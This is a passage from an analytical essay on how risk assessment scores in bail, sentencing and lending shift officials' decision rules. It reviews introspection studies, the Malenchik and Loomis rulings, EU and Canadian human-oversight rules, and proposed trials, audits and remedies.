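Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in their research on numbers. In an experiment described in their *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"*, 1,000 people chose between an expensive restaurant nearby and a cheaper one farther away. When the price was shown in numbers and the distance in footprint icons, 85.4% chose the cheaper restaurant, compared with 59.4% when the distance was shown in numbers and the price in cash icons.

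The researchers showed 500 other people a blank example of one of the two formats and asked whether cost or distance mattered more. Of those who expected to see cost in numbers, 72.4% said cost, compared with 76.4% of those who expected to see it in icons. The format had shifted choices by 26 percentage points, but it had no detectable effect on which factor people said mattered more.

Chang and colleagues used this result to rule out the idea that people take a number as a sign that something matters. The result is less direct evidence about whether people know what influences them, because the 500 people had made no choices of their own to report on. But it shows that asking people what matters to them can miss a large influence on what people choose.

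The effect persisted even when people saw the trade-off clearly. In another experiment, about conference locations, 77.6% of participants correctly saw that the options differed by the same amount on both qualities. Drawing attention to the size of the differences did not weaken the influence of the numbers.

### Plausible reasons and actual causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known account of such gaps. It reviews psychology experiments in which researchers changed people's behavior and then asked them about it. In one, people agreed to repeat a task that involved painful electric shocks. Those given only a weak reason for doing so learned faster and showed less physical reaction to the shocks than those given a good reason, but they did not describe the shocks as significantly less painful.

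Another of these experiments, by Bem and McConnell, tested whether people notice a change in their own opinions. Participants stated their view on a topic and a week later wrote an essay against that view. Those who felt they had freely chosen to write the essay moved toward the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People in the control group remembered their old opinions accurately.

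Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their behavior by judging what could plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. Their explanations are therefore correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

This theory predicts that people should be able to say that a risk score changed their estimates of risk, because a score is an obvious source of that information. They should tend not to notice that the score also made them care more about risk, because it is a much less obvious reason to do so.

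The evidence on estimates fits the first prediction. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 online participants predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their release, and showed 304 of them a score. They measured how far the score moved each person's predictions, from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete agreement with the tool. The average influence on predictions about a defendant was 0.61, and people who reported that the score influenced them more had generally been influenced more.

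Of the 156 people who described how they used the score, 79 said they started from it and adjusted, 58 made their own judgment first, ten followed it completely, and nine ignored it. In the 2021 study, Green and Chen cite their 2019 experiments as earlier cases of people failing to recognize a tool's influence. But *Disparate Interactions* found close to the opposite about whether people recognize how much a tool influences them.

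Participants were much worse at judging the quality of their own predictions and the tool's. The more confident they were, the less accurate their predictions tended to be, and their ratings of the tool's accuracy had no detectable relation to how well it had done on the cases they saw. They may also have missed patterns in their own responses. In the larger experiment of March 2019, only 4.4% of bail participants told Green and Chen that they had considered race. Yet when a plain numerical score was higher than the average unaided estimate, predictions moved about halfway toward the score for Black defendants (0.50) and only slightly for white defendants (0.12). Fogliato and colleagues did not find this difference in their own data.

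### Evidence that people know their own priorities

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that their data can't be trusted because participants may have responded to cues about what the researchers expected. Green and Chen's survey may have a similar problem. Their tutorial explained that bail and loan decisions involve more than risk, so participants who were then asked what officials should value may have repeated what it had taught them.

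*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. Each option had nine qualities, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each quality, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

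The two sets of weights matched closely. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies, where 1 is perfect agreement. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single quality, which is easy to report, but without these participants the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than paid observers did after seeing all their choices. This is evidence that people know something about their decisions that they could not have worked out just by watching themselves.

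Morris and colleagues also explain why older studies may have made people look less self-aware than they are. Those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the qualities and adds them together, but only 40% of participants in the new studies did so. The rest used shortcuts. A researcher who fits the wrong model to someone's choices will wrongly conclude that the person's account of those choices is mistaken.

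If bail and loan decisions work the same way, participants in the 2021 experiment may have known how much weight they were giving to risk. But Morris and colleagues did not try to shift anyone's weights during the task, so they could not test whether people notice a shift or know what caused it.

### No view of the other decision

An official who decides a case with a score never sees what they would have decided without it. At a perceived risk of 30%, for example, the fitted loan rules from 2021 give rejection rates of about 9% without a score and 19% with one. Roughly half of the rejections made with a score would therefore have happened anyway, but nothing in an applicant's file shows whether their rejection was one of them. The file will usually contain a plausible reason for rejection, such as a low income or a high interest rate.

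Participants would not notice the change by counting their rejections either, because the lower estimates and the harsher rule roughly cancelled out in Green and Chen's simulation, leaving about seven rejections in every 30 applications. Participants would have to know how much higher their estimates would have been without the scores to notice that the lower estimates should have led to fewer rejections.

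People could get part of the missing comparison by judging each case before looking at the score. One group in the March 2019 experiment estimated risk this way, and Green and Chen found that its final predictions were more accurate than any other group's. But the estimates this group made before seeing each case's score were already better than those of people who never saw scores. On the Brier scale, they averaged 0.772 against 0.750 for bail and 0.799 against 0.757 for loans. Participants had apparently learned from the scores on earlier cases.

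Earlier scores could change a decision rule in the same way. If they have already made a loan officer more cautious, the officer's first decision on the next application will be more cautious too, and comparing it with the final decision will understate the change. Seeing their estimates from before and after the score didn't make people better at judging their own accuracy either. In the loan setting, the more confident people in this group made worse predictions.

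### What judges say about the tools

Judges often say that risk tools have little effect on them. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020. The judges routinely ignored it and called it "useless" and "a waste of time." One told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." Some judges did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it.

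The judges' accounts were probably accurate, since the state sentencing commission's first analysis also found no impact. But the tool was an unusually weak test of whether judges notice an effect on their decisions, because it did not show them a risk score. The commission had removed the scores after years of public opposition, and the tool only encouraged judges to order more information about low- and high-risk defendants. Pruss found that many judges considered this information unhelpful or already had it.

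Judges who see scores but trust their own predictions more may underestimate the scores' influence, because they have little reason to suspect that a score affected their decision. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. But a judge's low regard for a tool doesn't prove that it influences the judge unnoticed, because the judge may actually be ignoring it.

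Many judges in Virginia said they relied mainly on their own experience, yet the tool's recommendation of leniency shortened sentences near the cutoff. Those judges may have been right about themselves, since the judges who used the tool could have produced the whole effect. If researchers could match survey answers to court records, they could check whether the recommendation also changed sentences among judges who said they didn't rely on it.

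Judges may notice some effects more easily than others. Several Virginia judges mentioned, without being prompted, that a low score gives them political cover, and a judge who worries about bad press is likely to know it. Judges may be less aware of being influenced by a number or a reminder of risk, since neither involves that worry.

### Asking about the decisions themselves

A better exit survey would ask participants what they had done. After the last loan decision, researchers could describe 100 applicants who each have a 30% chance of default and ask how many the participant would have rejected during the task. If people know their own rule, the answers should be about ten higher in the group that saw scores, the same difference as in the fitted rules.

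The researchers could then ask the people who had scores how many they would have rejected without the scores. Someone who correctly answered 19 to the first question and then answered 19 again would know their rule but not that it had changed, like the essay writers who remembered their new opinion as their old one. If they answered 9 to the second question instead, they would have noticed the change.

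Participants could still answer correctly by guessing, based on a general belief that scores make people cautious. Researchers could check this by using observers, as in Morris and colleagues' design. They would show the observers the same applications, scores and decisions, and pay them to guess how many applications the participant would have rejected without scores. If the observers were as accurate as the participants, the participants' answers would not be evidence that they had noticed any change while deciding.

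## What human oversight rules check and what they miss

Officials who don't notice that scores have changed how they weigh risk can't correct for the change. Courts and governments have written rules to prevent misuse of risk assessment tools, and most leave a person in charge of the decision. The rules differ in what they expect that person to do and in which failures they guard against.

### Two rulings on sentencing

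Anthony Malenchik, a 20-year-old with a long criminal record, pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had scored him on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which covers criminal history, work, family, friends and attitudes. His score of 41 put him in the high-risk category. The judge mentioned the score twice at sentencing and gave him six years, two of them suspended. He appealed, and in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set out how judges may use such scores.

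Under the ruling, a score can inform a judge's decision but not replace it. A judge may not treat the score as an aggravating circumstance (a reason for a longer sentence) or use it to set the sentence's overall length. The judge may use it to decide whether to suspend part of the sentence and how to design probation, and the defendant may present evidence against it. Otherwise, the justices left it to trial judges to give the tools "proper consideration and appropriate weight."

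Six years later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court imposed stricter limits. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps its formula secret, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

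In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but told judges not to use a risk score to decide whether to lock someone up or for how long. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised questions about racial bias, that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

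Both rulings guard against inaccurate scores and against judges who defer to them. The Wisconsin justices also recognized that sentences have purposes COMPAS was never meant to serve, including retribution and deterrence. But the rulings limit how judges use the score, not how much importance they attach to danger. Protecting the public is a legitimate reason for a sentence with or without a tool, so a judge who has become more concerned about danger can openly give that reason.

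Judges can also easily meet the requirement to give independent reasons, because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. Loomis's report listed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. A judge who gave risk more weight after seeing the score could cite the same record as an independent reason. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the justices concluded the score had carried little or no weight. That may be true, but a judge who was influenced without noticing it would have said the same thing.

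### European and Canadian rules

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including tools that judge whether a person is creditworthy. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

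These requirements don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU delayed them partly because standards bodies had missed their deadlines. By October 2026, those bodies had published a standard for quality management but none for human oversight.

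Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's provision on automation bias will be hard to enforce. They also criticize the Act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems. They think this focus leaves it poorly equipped to address how a system's design and the setting where people use it can cause the bias.

Even perfect enforcement of rules about automation bias would not address a changed decision rule, which is a separate problem. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, participants who saw risk scores still overestimated the risk of default, so they apparently relied on the scores too little, yet their decision rule became harsher. A warning about automation bias might have led them to trust the scores even less and keep more of their original overestimate.

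Canada's 2019 federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorted systems into four levels by their impact. At the top two levels, a human had to make the final decision. This requirement prevents a machine from deciding alone, but an official who reads a score and decides without further thought still meets it.

### An official who follows every rule

A loan officer could meet every requirement of the courts, the AI Act and the Canadian directive and still reject more applicants at the same level of risk once she has a risk assessment tool. Suppose the tool's scores are accurate, and she understands how it works and what it leaves out. She knows about automation bias, is free to ignore the scores, and gives reasons for rejecting applicants that don't depend on them. If her decisions follow the rules fitted to Green and Chen's data, she still rejects about 11% of applicants whose risk she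 puts at 20%, compared with 5% before she had scores.

Green objected to such rules more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies make faulty tools seem legitimate and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

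People do catch some of the tools' errors. Green and Chen acknowledge evidence that experts override some mistaken predictions. In a 2020 study of a child welfare hotline, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when a technical fault had made it show the wrong score. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools can't take into account. Discretion also let Virginia's judges keep treating youth as a reason for leniency.

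This is a good argument against making scores binding, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there is little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse. But the argument mainly concerns wrong scores, which a worker can recognize by knowing something about the family that contradicts them. When the score is right but the official's threshold has moved, the facts of the case don't reveal the change. The official also uses the new threshold to decide whether to override the tool, so the freedom to override can't be relied on to undo the change.

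### What audits measure

Agencies can also audit a tool after they adopt it. An accuracy audit compares scores with what people later did, so it doesn't measure how officials used the scores. Audits of overrides and total detentions measure officials' behavior, but they can still miss a change in the rule officials use to decide.

Suppose judges in a county see 1,000 defendants a year, of whom 600 have a 20% risk and 400 have a 40% risk. Without a tool, the judges overestimate everyone's risk by ten percentage points. The county then adopts a tool that estimates each defendant's risk correctly, and the judges believe it. The tool recommends releasing the 600 lower-risk defendants and detaining the 400 higher-risk ones. The table compares what happens if the judges keep their old decision rule and if they become more risk-averse.

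| | No tool | Tool, old rule | Tool, more risk-averse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of the safer 600 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Detained among them | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Perceived risk of the riskier 400 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Detained among them | 200 | 140 | 200 |
| Total detained | 320 | 200 | 320 |
| Decisions that differ from the tool's advice | 320 | 320 | 320 |

If the judges become more risk-averse, they keep 120 people a year in jail who would have gone home under the old rule. An auditor would find that the tool was accurate and that the number of detentions hadn't changed, even within each risk group. The auditor might conclude that the judges had ignored the scores, even though they had believed them completely.

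The override rate doesn't show the change either. Under the old rule, the judges detain 60 people against the tool's advice and release 260 against it. Under the new rule, they detain 120 and release 200, so the total is still 320. The totals match only because of the numbers chosen here, but any overall override rate can hide changes in opposite directions.

Something similar happened in Green and Chen's loan experiment, where the rejection rate hardly changed. It could also happen in courts, where Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges may have mostly ignored the tools, or the judges' risk estimates and decision rules may have changed in opposite directions, and we can't tell which from records of decisions alone.

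Auditors would be more likely to notice greater risk sensitivity if they sorted decisions by score. They might find more leniency at low scores and more strictness at high ones, as in the Dane County trial. But better estimates of risk could produce the same pattern, so they still wouldn't know whether the decision rule had changed.

### A check on the decision rule

A court could test whether risk scores change how judges weigh risk by adapting Green and Chen's design to real cases. It would provide scores for a random subset of decisions. Other judges or pretrial officers would read the same files and estimate each defendant's risk, half of them with the score and half without. Researchers would then use the regression from the 2021 study to compare how often judges with and without scores detained people at the same perceived risk.

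Researchers would need many estimates of the risk in each file, because random errors in perceived risk make a decision rule look flatter than it is. If people who see scores agree more closely, their average estimates will contain less error, and the rule with scores will look steeper for that reason alone. Researchers could correct for this by measuring how much the estimates vary in each group. After the trial, they could also ask the judges who made the decisions to estimate the risk in a sample of files, to check whether the separate group's estimates were a fair substitute.

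The court would also have to choose how to distribute the scores. In Dane County, the same judge saw scores in some cases and not in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this design can change how judges respond. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may ignore scores that appear in only half the cases but follow them if they appear in every case.

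They express this idea as a formula. In a case where the judge and the tool would disagree, the judge follows the tool with probability

J = b + a × (share of the judge's past cases that came with a score)

b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the tool, and a is how much that willingness grows with exposure. ρ is the difference between how often the tool recommends detention and how often the judge would detain people without it. The tool changes the detention rate by J × ρ.

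Suppose b is 0.3, a is 0.4 and ρ is 20 percentage points. If every judge sees scores in half of their cases, J settles at 0.5 and the trial measures an increase of 10 percentage points. If some judges always see scores and others never do, J is 0.7 for those who see them, and the trial measures an increase of 14 points. A court that plans to use the tool in every case needs the 14-point figure. The two figures always differ by a × ρ / 2.

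A trial can also overestimate a tool's effect. In another of Raji and Liu's models, judges have a limited capacity to act on high-risk ratings and respond less as they see more of them. If a trial shows scores in only half the cases, judges will respond more to each high-risk rating than they would if the tool were used everywhere. In a third model, judges lose trust in the tool as they see it make mistakes, so the result depends on how accurate the tool is during the trial.

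Raji and Liu ran simulations with the Dane County data, replacing the one real judge with two or three simulated ones. Changing how scores were divided among these judges altered the estimated effect of the PSA by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The simulations show how a study's design could distort its result, but they assume how judges behave rather than test it. Imai and colleagues had tested whether scores in some Dane County cases affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test varied only the order of cases. Half the cases always had scores, so the test couldn't detect an effect of changing that share.

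These models concern how often judges follow a tool, but the same problem could arise if the tool changes judges' decision rule. If seeing scores in half of their cases makes judges more cautious in the other half too, comparing the two halves will understate the change. A court could avoid this by randomly choosing some judges to see scores in all their cases and having the rest see none.

That would require many judges, because some are much harsher than others. If judges differ in harshness as much as Green and Chen's loan participants did, a trial with ten judges in each group would have a standard error of about 0.53 in the log-odds of detention. Such a trial could easily miss a change as large as the one they found, which was 0.74 at zero perceived risk. With 40 judges in each group, the standard error would be about 0.27, but few courts have 80 judges who set bail. A smaller court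 could record all its judges' decisions for a few months without scores, then give scores to half the judges and compare how much each group's decisions changed.

From January 2027, Oklahoma will require judges to consider risk scores. A law like this makes it hard to keep a comparison group without scores, so this kind of trial is easiest to run before the law takes effect. The results would also be the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to provide before they adopt a tool.

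### Recording a first judgment

Officials could write down their decision before they see the score. This might reduce the score's influence on their decision, and it would leave a record that auditors could compare with the final decision. Most of the evidence that this helps is about how people estimate risk, rather than what they decide. In Green and Chen's March 2019 experiment, people who made their own estimate before seeing the score made the most accurate final predictions.

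People may also become reluctant to change a decision once they have written it down. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment who answered before seeing the tool's estimate rarely changed a yes-or-no prediction to match it. A loan officer who has rejected an applicant because of an exaggerated fear of default may stand by the rejection even after seeing a low risk score. The remedy would preserve both the old decision rule and the mistakes that the score was supposed to correct.

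The closest test with real decisions is the Colombian bank trial, in which some credit committees decided before they saw the score. Even before seeing it, they behaved differently from committees without scores, apparently because they knew a score was coming. The trial didn't measure the committees' own estimates of risk, so we can't tell whether deciding first kept the score from changing how much weight they gave to risk.

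### Warnings

The Wisconsin justices expected the warnings they required to help judges choose "the appropriate weight to be given to the risk score." How much weight to give risk itself is a separate question, because a judge can doubt a score and still have become less willing to tolerate danger.

Suppose a judge would estimate a defendant's risk at 30% without a score, and the score is 50%. Without a warning, the judge moves halfway toward the score, to 40%. With a warning, the judge moves only a quarter of the way, to 35%. The judge used to detain people above 42%, and would have released the defendant in both cases. But if seeing scores has lowered that threshold to 33%, the judge will detain the defendant in both cases, so the warning reduces the score's influence as intended without changing the outcome.

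A warning could instead tell officials that seeing a score may make them harsher than they would otherwise be toward people with the same risk. None of the experiments on how scores affect decisions tested such a warning. Chang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it would work, because numbers still influenced people even when the researchers drew attention to the size of the differences between the options. Officials who took the warning seriously would also have to guess how much to adjust their decisions.

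### Explanations tried with judges

Many researchers hope that explaining a tool's output will help people use it better. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactual explanations, which show how a recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different. An explanation might show that the tool would have recommended a milder option if the defendant had one fewer conviction. If small changes like this often alter the recommendation, a judge might trust it less.

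The researchers interviewed eight sitting judges from two states. All of them worked in districts that used the PSA, and they had been on the bench for an average of 16 years. The judges read the records of invented defendants, based on real cases from Iowa, along with the tool's recommendation. They thought aloud as they chose conditions of release, then saw the explanation and could change their minds. Each judge got through an average of four or five cases in about an hour.

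The explanations did not change the judges' decisions. At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood that the facts were hypothetical, they ignored them because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. They still ignored them after the researchers explained what judges could learn about the tool from these facts. Yacoby and colleagues suspect this is because legal training teaches judges to ask what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not if the defendant had been a different person.

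Eight judges are too few to establish how other judges would respond, but their reactions were very consistent. The study doesn't show whether explanations could stop the tool from changing a judge's decision rule, because every judge saw the recommendation before the explanation and the researchers did not compare decisions at the same perceived risk. The explanations also describe how the tool reaches its result, which would not help a judge who understands the score but has started to give risk more weight.

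### Numbers for the costs of detention

Stating the harms of detention as numbers has the most direct evidence, because researchers have isolated the cause it addresses. In Chang and colleagues' promotion experiment, people's choices were distorted when only one of two likelihoods was given as a number, and giving both as numbers removed most of the distortion.

Participants had the same information in every version, so the experiment tested the weight they gave to each consideration. But it involved a hypothetical promotion, not an official with a risk score, so it did not test the decision rule in bail or lending. The remedy also wouldn't help if the score changed decisions for another reason, such as fear of blame.

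A court would face difficulties that the researchers didn't. It could perhaps estimate the chance that a defendant will lose a job after a week in jail, but not how much a child would suffer without a parent. If numbers attract attention, harms that nobody can measure may count for even less once the report includes two numbers instead of one. Someone would also have to choose which harms to include, and that choice could change how judges balance them against risk.

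The trial that tests for a changed decision rule could also test this remedy. A third group of judges would see the score next to an estimate of how much detention would harm the defendant, and a separate set of readers would estimate the risk from the same report. If the remedy works, judges in the third group should detain people at each level of perceived risk about as often as judges without scores do.
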